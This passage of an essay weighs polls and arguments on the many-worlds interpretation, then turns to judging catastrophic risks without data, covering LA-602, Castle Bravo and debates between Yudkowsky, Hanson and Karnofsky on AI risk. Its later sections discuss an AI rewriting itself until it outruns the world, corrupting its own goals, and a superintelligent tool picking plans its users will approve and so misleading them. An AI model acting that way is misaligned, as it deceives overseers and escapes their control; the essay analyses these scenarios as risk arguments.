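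Two smaller polls appeared in the same year. Jedlička and colleagues polled researchers at Czech institutions, and 2 of the 30 answers on interpretation favored many-worlds. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 9 of 81 respondents considered many-worlds the interpretation most likely to be correct.

| Poll | Answers | Copenhagen | Many-worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
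| Tegmark, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 17% |
| Schlosshauer and colleagues, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 18% |
| Sivasundaram and Nielsen, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 6% |
| Jedlička and colleagues, 2025 | 30 | 60% | 7% |
| *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics*, 2025 | 81 | 28% | 11% |
| Nature, 2025 | 1,101 | 36% | 15%, with consistent histories |

In the polls in the table, somewhere between 5% and 20% of the physicists who answered favored many-worlds, so it has real support but nowhere near a majority. Support is similar among professional philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly a fifth of those who answered the quantum question favored many-worlds, and about as many favored hidden-variable theories, such as pilot-wave theory.

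In *And the Winner is… Many-Worlds!* Yudkowsky described many-worlds as slowly persuading scientists as more graduate students grew up familiar with it. The polls show no such rise in support, though their samples differ too much to rule one out. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke Nature's results down by career stage and found a mixture of views in every generation.

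Choosing an interpretation in a poll is also a weaker commitment than believing it. Only 24 percent of Nature's respondents thought their choice was correct, while the rest called it adequate or merely useful. A forum user, DrChinese, reads the data in *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality* as showing that 3 percent of all respondents both chose many-worlds and were confident in it, which would be about one in five of those who chose it. Tegmark (2009), *Many Worlds in Context*, reports a similar gap at a September 2007 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Everett's theory. Of about 50 people, 19 chose the option for many-worlds or consistent histories without collapse. Only 14 were comfortable saying that the parallel universes are as real as our own, and 26 were not.

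Yudkowsky can fairly say that much of the majority against him has not studied the question. Most of the physicists who answered Sivasundaram and Nielsen's survey did not know what the measurement problem was, and the two researchers suspect that many chose Copenhagen by default. In Nature's poll, only 20 percent of those who had done research on the philosophy or foundations of quantum theory chose Copenhagen. But Yudkowsky can't say that those who have studied the question agree with him, because they are split among several alternatives.

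### Where the idea of a majority came from

A much higher figure circulated in the 1990s, implying that most leading cosmologists accept many-worlds. It came from L. David Raub's poll, taken before 1991, of 72 "leading quantum cosmologists and other quantum field theorists". About 42 of them, or 58 percent, agreed with the statement "Yes, I think MWI [the many-worlds interpretation] is true". The physicist Frank Tipler reported the result in his 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality*, and Michael Price's online guide to Everett's theory spread it further.

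People usually repeat the figure without explaining how Raub chose the 72. Price's guide lists Murray Gell-Mann among the supporters, but Gell-Mann worked on consistent histories and had reservations about talk of many worlds, so Raub's poll may have had the same classification problem as Nature's. Quantum cosmologists are also an unusual group because they apply quantum mechanics to the whole universe. That leaves no outside observer to cause a collapse, which makes Copenhagen awkward for their work. Even if the 58 percent was accurate, it described one specialty more than thirty years ago.

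Readers have sometimes attributed a similar claim to Yudkowsky, who wrote in "Quantum Explanations", the essay that opened his series, that his view was "probably the majority view among theoretical physicists". He was referring to realism about the quantum state, the position that the equations describe something that exists rather than what people know. A physicist can be a realist and believe in collapse or pilot waves. He was more careful about many-worlds, writing in "And the Winner is… Many-Worlds!" that a majority of theoretical physicists "may or may not" endorse it, since the polls conflicted.

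Nature's poll gives little support to the claim about realism, though the poll wasn't limited to theorists and came 17 years later. In it, 36 percent of respondents said the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, represents physical reality at least in part. 47 percent called it a tool for predicting results, and 8 percent called it a description of people's beliefs.

### What the leading advocates claim

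Some supporters of many-worlds have thought about the subject for decades. David Deutsch, who helped to found quantum computing, thinks a theory's purpose is to explain the world and that prediction only tests whether it does. In his view, the interference of a single particle with itself already shows that other universes exist, and a quantum computer would show it more vividly by spreading a calculation across them. The founder of Google's quantum computing group repeated this idea in 2024 when he announced a chip called Willow. But rival interpretations, such as pilot-wave theory, predict the same output from the chip, so its success doesn't favor many-worlds over them.

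David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, argues in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) that the worlds are patterns in the quantum state, not an additional assumption. He considers them real in the way that tigers are real, although tigers don't appear in any fundamental equation. The physicist Sean Carroll told *Nature* that many-worlds requires "a dramatic readjustment of our intuitions", which he thinks people should expect from a fundamental account of reality.

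Tegmark writes that Everett's many-worlds theory has only one postulate, which is that every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation. The universe is an isolated system, so it obeys the equation too, and no collapse ever happens. Yudkowsky's simplicity argument looks so strong at first because the theory needs no other postulate.

### Why the Born rule is a difficulty

The main technical dispute is whether Everett can stop there. The Schrödinger equation contains no probabilities, yet physicists test quantum mechanics by comparing predicted probabilities with how often they see each result. They get the probabilities from the Born rule, which squares the amplitudes. A collapse theorist can write the rule into the law of collapse, so that the state becomes LEFT with one probability and RIGHT with another. In many-worlds both results occur for certain, so it isn't clear what the probabilities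 refer to.

Tegmark thinks part of this puzzle has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. Suppose a hospital sedates a woman, makes a perfect copy of her, and lets the two wake in identical rooms numbered 0 and 1. She knows beforehand everything that will happen, but each woman who wakes will be unsure of her room number until she opens the door. If the hospital repeats the copying until there are 1,024 women, each with a ten-digit string of zeros and ones on her door, 89 percent of them will find between three and seven ones, and their strings will look to them like coin tosses. So someone can know everything that will happen and still be unsure of her own place in it, and counting copies gives sensible odds.

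Counting branches conflicts with the Born rule when the amplitudes are unequal. Suppose the Born rule gives LEFT a probability of 2/3 and RIGHT a probability of 1/3. On the simplest count, there are two branches, one for each outcome, so counting gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

Experiments refute that answer. If a laboratory repeats the measurement 300 times, it should see about 200 LEFTs. There are 2^300 possible records, and if every branch counts equally, most of them have close to 150 LEFTs. Fewer than one in a hundred million has 200 or more. Someone who believed in many-worlds, counted branches this way and expected to find herself in a typical one would have to regard the actual results of physics as an almost incredible accident. She needs a reason to weight branches by their squared amplitudes. Tegmark lists this among the few common worries about Everett's theory that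 are specific to quantum mechanics.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the origin of the Born rule was an open problem, but he denied that this helped single-world theories. He compared it to unsolved questions about natural selection, which biologists expect to answer within biology and do not treat as evidence for a creator. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, that physicists have ruled out single-world theories as thoroughly as biologists have ruled out special creation.

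### The Deutsch-Wallace derivation

Deutsch proposed in 1999 that the answer lies in how a rational person would bet, and Wallace later developed the idea into a formal proof. They imagine someone who accepts many-worlds, knows the amplitudes, and has to choose between bets that pay different amounts in different branches. They try to show that she must value each bet as if the squared amplitudes were probabilities.

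Suppose a sensor's two possible results, LEFT and RIGHT, have equal amplitudes. One bet pays a bettor $100 if the sensor shows LEFT and nothing if it shows RIGHT, and another bet swaps the prizes. After paying out, the bookmaker erases every trace of the result except the money. Both bets then produce the same final state, with equal amplitudes for a branch where she has $100 and a branch where she has nothing. If she cares only about the money, she has no reason to prefer either bet, so she must give LEFT and RIGHT equal weight.

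For the case of 2/3 and 1/3, the amplitudes are √(2/3) and √(1/3). Now let some irrelevant quantum event, which doesn't affect the prize, split the LEFT branch into two equal parts:

```
before:  √(2/3) LEFT  +  √(1/3) RIGHT

after:   √(1/3) LEFT-a  +  √(1/3) LEFT-b  +  √(1/3) RIGHT
```

The Schrödinger equation keeps the sum of the squared amplitudes constant, so the squared amplitude of 2/3 divides into 1/3 and 1/3. The three branches now have equal amplitudes, so by the earlier step they should get equal weight. Two of them are LEFT, which gives LEFT a total weight of 2/3. The same method works for any fractions, and an assumption of continuity extends it to amplitudes whose squares are not fractions.

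This argument is clever, and it explains why the squares matter rather than the amplitudes themselves. The main objection is to the step where the irrelevant event splits LEFT, which requires the bettor not to care that two people now hold the prize instead of one. If she instead weighed each successor equally, she would give LEFT a weight of 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it. That policy conflicts with the Born rule, but a critic can reasonably ask what makes it irrational.

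Wallace replies that nobody could follow it. Stray light and air molecules keep splitting every branch, and the number of branches depends on how finely one describes them, so there is no definite number of successors to care about. Critics can accept this and still doubt that rationality requires weighting branches by their squared amplitudes. The philosopher David Albert also objects that a proof about how believers should bet does not explain why laboratories have found the frequencies they have. Physicists came to accept quantum mechanics because of those frequencies, without any prior commitment to bet in a particular way.

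Supporters of many-worlds disagree among themselves about this. Scott Aaronson, in the comments on *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, says he has met some who believe Everett solved the problem in 1957. Others credit Deutsch and Wallace or a later proposal, and still others consider it unsolved. Aaronson thinks quantum mechanics without collapse may not logically entail the Born rule, though the rule is almost the only one that fits the mathematics. The physicist Daniel Harlow replied that this view disqualified Aaronson as a follower of Everett, because it treats the probabilities as an additional ingredient as fundamental as the equation.

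The argument from simplicity depends heavily on whether the derivation of the Born rule succeeds. If it fails, many-worlds needs the rule as another postulate, which makes its description longer than the one-line version suggests.

### The rivals

The rivals that Porter accused Yudkowsky of leaving out matter because an argument against collapse does little to support many-worlds if another theory also has no collapse.

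Pilot-wave theory is the best known of these. It keeps the whole quantum state, which never collapses, and adds particles that always have definite positions and whose motion the wave guides. When the sensor interacts with the particle on one side or the other, the wave spreads into both branches, but the matter ends up in only one. Outcomes appear random because we don't know exactly where the particles started. The theory needs an additional equation for the particles' motion and an assumption about their starting positions. It also implies that events in one place can instantly affect particles far away, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. Deutsch objects that the empty branches of the wave still contain everything needed for people and planets, so the theory has parallel worlds even though its supporters deny it. A pilot-wave theorist answers that people consist of particles,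 and those branches contain none.

The theory normally makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. In July 2025, however, a group studying how particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speed they had measured did not fit the theory. Gibney describes this work as one of several new attempts to tell the interpretations apart.

Retrocausal theories, such as the transactional interpretation that Porter cited, use backward causation to explain pairs of entangled particles, whose measured properties agree in ways that ordinary shared history can't account for. In these theories, an influence runs back in time along one particle's path to their common source and then forward along the other's, so nothing has to cross the space between them faster than light. Hardly any physicists have adopted the idea, and at most 1 percent of Nature's respondents chose it, but that is weak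 evidence about its description length.

Some physicists reject the assumption that produces the dilemma. If the quantum state is a summary of what an observer should expect, then collapse is a change in that summary when she learns the result, and no part of reality disappears. Zeilinger holds a view like this. On this view, the theory may no longer describe what the world is like when nobody is making predictions about it. Many realists find that unacceptable, but it is a different objection from the one Yudkowsky raised against collapse.

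Objective-collapse theories are different because they change the physics. In the best-known version, which Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in the 1980s, each particle collapses to a definite position at random, on average about once in 300 million years. A single atom in a laboratory will therefore almost never collapse. But a visible object contains about 10^23 particles with linked positions, so one of them will collapse in less than a millionth of a second and give the whole object a definite position. The theory provides an exact law for collapse that doesn't mention measurement or observers, which answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had specified one.

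It also predicts that large enough objects will fail to show interference, and that collapsing particles will give off faint radiation. In 2019 a group in Vienna observed interference in molecules of up to 2,000 atoms. In 2020 researchers working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported a search for the radiation that found none, which ruled out the simplest form of a related theory in which gravity causes the collapse. Experimenters have found no sign of collapse, but versions with weaker effects have not been ruled out, and data can settle whether these rivals are right. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's report, notes that 58 percent of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches.

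### Can description length rank the interpretations?

Yudkowsky believed that physicists resist many-worlds because they neglect simplicity. Sivasundaram and Nielsen asked their respondents what would make them support one of two theories with the same predictions, and a clear majority chose simplicity and consistency. So physicists do care about simplicity, but they may still judge it badly, as Yudkowsky supposed, by counting worlds instead of measuring the length of the laws.

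The length of the laws is hard to measure because it depends on what the program must print. Solomonoff induction, the scheme Yudkowsky relied on, compares the lengths of programs that reproduce a record of observations. A many-worlds program that only computed the entire quantum state would not meet this requirement, because the state contains every possible record and the program must print the one the physicist has.

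To do so, it must pick out one branch, which takes the fewest bits on average if branches with larger squared amplitudes get shorter codes. For the measurement with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, that takes an average of about 0.92 bits per reading, or 920 bits for a thousand readings. A collapse program needs the same 920 bits to specify which way each collapse went. It also needs a rule for when a collapse happens, while the many-worlds program needs a rule for finding a notebook inside a quantum state. Nobody has written either program, and by this count it is far from obvious that the many-worlds program is shorter.

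One could reply that a theory has to describe the world but doesn't have to output any particular observer's records. By that standard, many-worlds is clearly simpler than a theory that adds a law of collapse to the same equation, and probably simpler than pilot-wave theory, which adds an equation of motion. But this reply depends on a choice about what simplicity should apply to, and Bayes's rule doesn't determine that choice. There is also no obvious way to compare many-worlds with a view on which the quantum state doesn't describe a world at all.

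People also disagree about whether a program's length is the only thing to count. In the comments on *The bullet-swallowers*, a post Aaronson wrote after reading Yudkowsky's essays on many-worlds, a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's measure doesn't penalize a short program for using enormous amounts of memory. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed an alternative, the speed prior, which penalizes programs that take a long time to run. The reader thought it would weigh heavily against many-worlds.

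Yudkowsky answered that the speed prior makes stupid predictions about physics. It assigns a total probability of at most 1/N to all explanations that need more than N steps, and Schmidhuber himself had inferred from it that large quantum computers would not work well. The number of steps an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system seems to grow exponentially with the system's size. Yudkowsky calculated that a person who did one experiment per second for a lifetime could not gather enough evidence to overcome such a penalty and conclude that even an object a twentieth of a millimeter wide had been in a superposition. Aaronson was more open to counting computational resources against a theory. Nobody has found a physical device that quickly solves the hardest puzzles in computer science, and it seems reasonable to him to prefer theories in which nature does not need one.

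Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the speed prior. According to its makers, the Willow chip performs a calculation that would take the fastest ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. The speed prior gives such machines almost no probability, so it has predicted badly. This argument doesn't help with the notebook problem, because the programs there differ in what they print and not in how long they run.

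### Aaronson's objection to the Copernican comparison

Aaronson is a useful critic because he accepts so much of the case for many-worlds. In his 2012 post on Copernicanism, he agrees that many-worlds does not violate Occam's razor. He considers it the obvious reading of quantum mechanics for anyone who applies the theory to the whole universe and assumes that no future discovery will change the picture. He also finds the existing alternatives contrived. He denies only that many-worlds is as plainly true as the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun.

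His first reason is that the inference to many worlds is "brittle". Physicists can say what would rule out the other branches, whereas it's hard to think of any discovery that would make it reasonable to put the Earth back at the center of the solar system. Dirk Bouwmeester and others proposed an experiment that would put a small object into a superposition of two positions and test whether the two slightly different gravitational fields can interfere. Aaronson expected the result would probably confirm quantum mechanics, as every earlier test had. But nobody had tested the theory in that range, and physicists don't yet know how to combine it with gravity in general. If the interference failed to appear, he wrote, that single experiment could eliminate the whole ensemble of parallel universes.

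The novelist Greg Egan objected in the comments that gravity might destroy the interference without any collapse, by carrying away information just as stray air molecules do. Aaronson agreed that this could happen. But he thought that if the loss was irreversible for some fundamental reason, physicists could explain everything they experience without the other branches. He would then no longer feel forced to believe in them.

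Aaronson's other reason concerns the charge of parochialism, in which defenders of many-worlds say that treating our branch as the real one is like treating our planet as the center of the universe. We can imagine flying a spaceship out of the solar system and seeing the Earth as one small planet among several, but we can't step outside the quantum state to look at all its branches. The nearest equivalent would be to put a conscious person into a superposition of two states of mind and then observe the two interfering. Aaronson does not know whether that is possible even in principle, and he thinks people shouldn't call their opponents idiots over a question so entangled with the nature of consciousness.

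Aaronson gives a mathematical comparison in *The bullet-swallowers*. A Taylor series is a sum of simple terms that can match a function extremely well near one point. The series for the sine function works at any distance from that point, but a series for the logarithm built around the number 1 works close to 1 and fails beyond 2. Someone who has checked a series only near 1 can't tell whether it will keep working farther out. Quantum mechanics has passed every test near the scale of atoms, and many-worlds assumes that it also holds for people, planets and the universe. Aaronson asked himself whether it does and said that he "wouldn't give much more informative odds than 50/50".

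That estimate is surprisingly low for someone who was willing to bet $100,000 that large quantum computers are possible. It concerns physics, so counting lines of code more carefully won't improve it, because the shortest program that fits the current data may not fit future data. In 2021 he called Everett's interpretation the best "crutch" for most of his students, and said that people could call him a many-worlder only in that sense.

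### How sure should a persuaded reader be?

Suppose a reader has followed the argument and found no mistake in it. How confident should she be in its conclusion? The philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg addressed this in their paper "Probing the Improbable". They were concerned with calculations that give tiny probabilities of disaster, such as those for the Large Hadron Collider, and they pointed out that the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be much greater than the probability it yields. The same reasoning applies to an argument that makes a conclusion almost certain:

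P(conclusion) = P(sound) × P(conclusion if sound) + P(unsound) × P(conclusion if unsound)

Say that the reader gives the argument a probability of 0.8 of being sound, and that if it is sound then many-worlds is 99.9 percent likely. If the argument turned out to be unsound, she would fall back on her other evidence, including what physicists think, and give many-worlds a probability of 0.2. The result is

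0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.7992 + 0.04 ≈ 0.84

She should believe in many-worlds at odds of about 5 to 1, rather than the 999 to 1 she would get by taking the argument at face value. If she replaces 0.999 with 0.999999, the answer is still about 0.84. She can only become much more confident in many-worlds by becoming surer that the argument is sound.

The simplicity argument is sound only if the quantum state is real, the Schrödinger equation holds at every scale, description length is the right measure and is applied to the right thing, and the Born rule adds no more complexity than collapse does. A reader who gives each of these four conditions a probability of 0.95 and treats them as independent gets about 0.81 for all four together. If she instead gives the second condition even odds, as Aaronson does, and grants the other three, the probability of soundness is 0.5 and her final confidence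 is about 0.6.

The 0.8 is only an example, and Yudkowsky would certainly put it higher. To end up 99 percent sure of many-worlds, a reader who would still give it a probability of 0.2 if the argument failed has to be almost 99 percent sure that every part of the argument holds.

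## Can a new danger be judged before there is data on it?

Nothing much happens to a person who is wrong about many-worlds. People who are wrong about a new danger may not get a second chance, and the third defense of Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute builds on this difference. Critics had complained that the Institute made alarming claims about machines that nobody could study because nobody had built one. Defenders reply with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

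- A few kinds of disaster would be permanent, so people could not learn from the first one and do better next time.
- The most direct evidence of such a danger would be the disaster itself, which comes too late to help.
- Waiting for that evidence means carrying on in the meantime, and carrying on is a decision that can turn out badly like any other.
- People therefore have to decide using theory and indirect evidence.

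The best-known statement of the first step is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to cope with car accidents and epidemics because these happened many times and the survivors could change their habits. With an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He lists ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ranked very roughly by probability, and puts a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to do it.

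Bostrom also explains how something can be a risk even if it could never have happened. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later showed that this was impossible, but the people deciding whether to go ahead could only use what they knew, so for them the test carried some risk.

A person can have good reason to guard against a danger that she thinks is probably not real. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the loss has probability p without it. On average the precaution pays for itself if

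p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If the loss would be a thousand times as bad as taking the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1 percent. So the irreversibility argument can justify precautions on evidence far too weak to justify believing that the disaster will happen. It doesn't justify the Institute's stronger claim, that a disaster is likely unless the builders of advanced AI take great care. That claim requires a high p, and the permanence of a disaster doesn't affect its probability. A precaution can also cause a permanent loss, if it stops people from ever developing something valuable, and then C is large too.

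Yudkowsky argued in his May 2008 essay "Faster Than Science" that people can do reasonably well with limited evidence. He quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new theory wins because its opponents eventually die, and asked whether an individual could get to the truth sooner. He pointed out that scientists choose which hypotheses to test before they have the results. Wrong hypotheses vastly outnumber right ones, so if scientists chose at random, they would hardly ever test a right one. They must therefore have some ability to recognize promising ideas before they have decisive evidence. This is a good argument that the ability exists, but scientists also discard most of the ideas that look promising after testing them, which they can't do when a danger is unsafe to test.

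### Two calculations about bombs

Edward Teller raised the worry about the atmosphere in 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. A bomb might heat the air so much that the reactions kept themselves going and spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this would not happen. In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed a fuller analysis, the Los Alamos report LA-602. Five atomic bombs had exploded by then, so the report came too late to influence the decision to risk the first test, but it mattered for the much larger bombs that Teller hoped to build.

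A fire spreads only if each newly burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. The three physicists applied the same idea to hot air. The reactions add energy, and fast-moving electrons give it off as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. They called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

When this ratio is above 1, the hot region cools and the reactions die out. The physicists understood the losses well, but nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that the nuclei would react whenever they touched, which gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area for nuclei). The closest measurement they had was for neutrons striking nitrogen, which gave at most about an eighth of a barn.

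Even with these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably thin at temperatures over 100 billion degrees, where losses fell to about 1.6 times gains. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to burn about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear fuel with perfect efficiency and put all of the energy into the air. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In still larger explosions, electrons would also pass energy to light, which would drain the heat faster.

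Despite its result, the report could not rule out that some more complicated form of burning would sustain itself, and it recommended more research because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The question came up again in the 1970s after an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeated the fear, as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts.

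Yudkowsky admired this candor. In "LA-602 vs. RHIC Review", from June 2008, he contrasted it with a public report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together on Long Island. Before the collider started up, its laboratory asked a panel of physicists whether the collisions could destroy the world, for instance by creating strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) reported the panel's conclusion that existing evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" such disasters. According to a LessWrong summary, *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs RHIC Review*, Yudkowsky judged LA-602 a genuine discussion of risk and the collider report a work of public relations. He suggested that an honest assessment might now be possible only if it were classified, written for scientists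 and kept from the public for fifty years.

Yudkowsky's readers objected that people can't decide whether to accept a risk if nobody will tell them about it. They also argued that Teller's group could be candid because the military would fund bombs anyway, so secrecy may have had little to do with it. One reader asked how anyone could investigate every imaginable doomsday. Yudkowsky answered that both of these cases had passed the point where somebody should do a careful analysis. He added that he was asking only for analysis, which has to meet a much lower standard than stopping a project does.

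The collider panel may have deserved more credit, because it had a kind of evidence that Teller's group lacked. *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* notes that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Bostrom finds this kind of argument reassuring but not conclusive, since a collider may differ from cosmic rays in some way besides energy. Still, there was plenty of evidence relevant to the danger in 1999, even without direct observations of the new machine.

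A later bomb test went much worse than its designers had calculated. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. They knew that lithium-6 would absorb a neutron and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But the bomb produced neutrons fast enough to split it:

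```
lithium-6  +  neutron       →  helium  +  tritium
lithium-7  +  fast neutron  →  helium  +  tritium  +  neutron
```

The second reaction produced a lot of extra tritium, which fueled more fusion. That fusion released more fast neutrons, which caused more fission in the bomb's uranium casing. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

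These designers had an excellent theory and many measurements, and they still left out a reaction. Their case illustrates what Ord and his colleagues warned about, that an argument may be less reliable than the number it produces. An important difference from LA-602 is that the Bravo team wanted a best estimate, so they had no reason to assume the worst about lithium-7. Teller's group only needed to show that the danger stayed below a limit, so they could assume the worst about everything they had thought of. That protected them against getting a number wrong but not against a process that had not occurred to them, which is why they mentioned the possibility of a less simple form of burning. Weapon designers learned from Bravo to include lithium-7, but if LA-602 had contained a similar omission, and it had mattered, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

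### What an argument about future AI could draw on

Yudkowsky made his case about AI in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples explains why testing a weak system might not help. In a story that researchers tell, which may not be true, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did very well, even on photographs it had not been trained on, but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a system can behave as its builders want in every situation they test, but for reasons that stop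 working in a new situation. If an AI became far more capable than its builders, both it and they would be in a very new situation.

In another example, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. Below 1, it died out, and just above 1, it grew exponentially. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to improve its own design might have a similar threshold, so its progress would look slow until it suddenly became very fast.

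The comparison illustrates how slow progress could turn into rapid growth, but it also shows what a theory of AI lacked. Fermi took neutron counts as the stack rose and used them to predict which layer would take the reaction past the threshold. In 2008, nobody knew how to measure how much one improvement to an AI would help it find the next. There was no agreed unit of intelligence and no equation for its growth, so nobody could calculate anything like a safety factor. Assuming the worst about each uncertain quantity, as Teller's group did, narrows the answer only if somebody has first written down how the quantities combine, because otherwise the worst case can be any disaster a person imagines.

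Yudkowsky did have relevant evidence. Natural selection had produced human brains from ape brains in a few million years, with enormous effects on other species. Computers already ran much faster than neurons, and programmers knew that software does what they wrote, which is not always what they meant. These facts make it hard to dismiss the possibility that a capable AI would be dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it probably would be, because a person could accept all of them and still expect the builders to notice and fix the problems along the way.

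### Hanson's demand for tested abstractions

Robin Hanson made this complaint in a debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias at the end of 2008. Hanson took the possibility of drastic change seriously. He had estimated that the world economy doubled about once every 900 years under farming and about once every 15 years under industry. He calculated that if another change of that size came, the economy might double in weeks. But he expected the growth to spread through the whole economy, as it had before. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, perhaps within days.

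Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson thought that new concepts and theories are far too easy to invent, and that people should find out which ones work by testing them where there is a lot of data. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many industries over many years. Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, such as "optimization power" and "recursive self-improvement", which hardly anyone had tested. Hanson wanted him to show that they could explain familiar cases before he used them to predict an unfamiliar one.

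In "The Weak Inside View" (November 2008), Yudkowsky recalls meeting Hanson at a conference in Oxford. Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fit past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his view should produce numbers.

He replied that the outside view works best when the new case resembles the old ones in relevant ways. But every growth rate in Hanson's data came from a world where human brains did the inventing and stayed much the same, and AI would change that. For such cases, he recommended a weak inside view, which considers only what causes what and draws loose conclusions about direction. He agreed that a strong inside view, which tries to predict dates and quantities from the details, usually fails. For example, if chip designers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, faster chips would mean faster designers,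 so chips would probably improve faster than they do now. This prediction includes no dates and doesn't require a history of similar cases.

This seems right but incomplete. Hanson's evidence was also thinner than his method suggests, because it came from only two or three transitions in human history. But a weaker inside view supports weaker conclusions. Loose reasoning about causes can show that designers running on chips would speed up progress. To conclude that one project would overtake the whole world in days, Yudkowsky also needed to know the rate at which improvements get harder to find. He offered human evolution as a sign that this rate is not very high. That was at least the kind of known case Hanson had asked for, though it didn't convince him.

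### Karnofsky's critique and the Institute's answers

When Karnofsky published his long critique in May 2012, the Institute had already had years to respond to such complaints. He made three objections to the substance of its case, one of which was to launching an AI based on a proof.

Second, Karnofsky argued that the Institute had neglected the distinction between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would take control of the car. Karnofsky thought a highly intelligent AI could work as a tool, so that people could read its plans, ask about them and reject the bad ones. If so, its builders could experiment safely, and the irreversibility argument would be much weaker.

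Yudkowsky answered in June 2012 in "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'". He argued that a driver can judge a suggested route because she knows what a good route is like, but people would want a superintelligent tool for problems they couldn't solve themselves. If it designed a treatment that no biologist would have thought of, they might be unable to tell from the plan what the treatment would do. The tool would also have to choose which of an enormous number of possible plans and explanations to show them. If it chose those that its users were most likely to approve, it might mislead them without anyone intending it. He also denied that tool AI was an obvious alternative that the Institute had overlooked, since other critics each had a favorite solution of their own.

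Karnofsky's remaining substantive objection was that the Institute's scenario required many things to be true at once, which made it less probable than any one of them. Yudkowsky had earlier argued on LessWrong that his main conclusions were much simpler than they looked. He said that most possible artificial minds would not share human values, and that the long arguments only served to remove people's reasons for expecting otherwise. But engineers will select and adjust systems to do what they want rather than choose one at random from all possible minds, so we can infer little from the fraction of possible minds that are dangerous until we know how well this selection works.

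Yudkowsky said the Institute had never supposed that mathematical proof could guarantee a good outcome in the real world. He wanted proofs about an AI's own code to help keep one part of the risk low, the chance that the AI would corrupt its goals while rewriting itself. Other parts would need other methods. The chance of corruption accumulates with each rewrite, so an AI that rewrites itself a million times needs that chance to be extremely small at each step. At one in a million per step, it would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

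Karnofsky also thought that the Institute resisted feedback it could get sooner. He had proposed that it test itself on something with a quicker result, such as commercially useful AI tools. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director at the time, accepted many of his criticisms of how it had been run and described what the staff were doing to improve. Outsiders could at least check how well the Institute was managed, though good management is not evidence that a theory of AI is correct.

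Karnofsky's doubts about theory weaken the Institute's remedy more than its warning. People would have to be nearly certain that their theory was right before launching a supposedly safe superintelligence, but a serious possibility that it is wrong is enough reason to hold back. The irreversibility argument therefore strengthens Karnofsky's case against the launch. It gives less support to donating to the Institute, because that case also depends on whether the money would reduce the danger. Karnofsky refused to let the enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability that it would. Otherwise, anyone could justify a request for donations by describing a large enough disaster.

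### The evidence dilemma

Governments now face a similar problem. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The newsletter Transformer noted at the time that academics, executives and politicians had suddenly begun calling for "evidence-based policy". Many of them opposed the bill, and their position implied that governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until researchers knew more.

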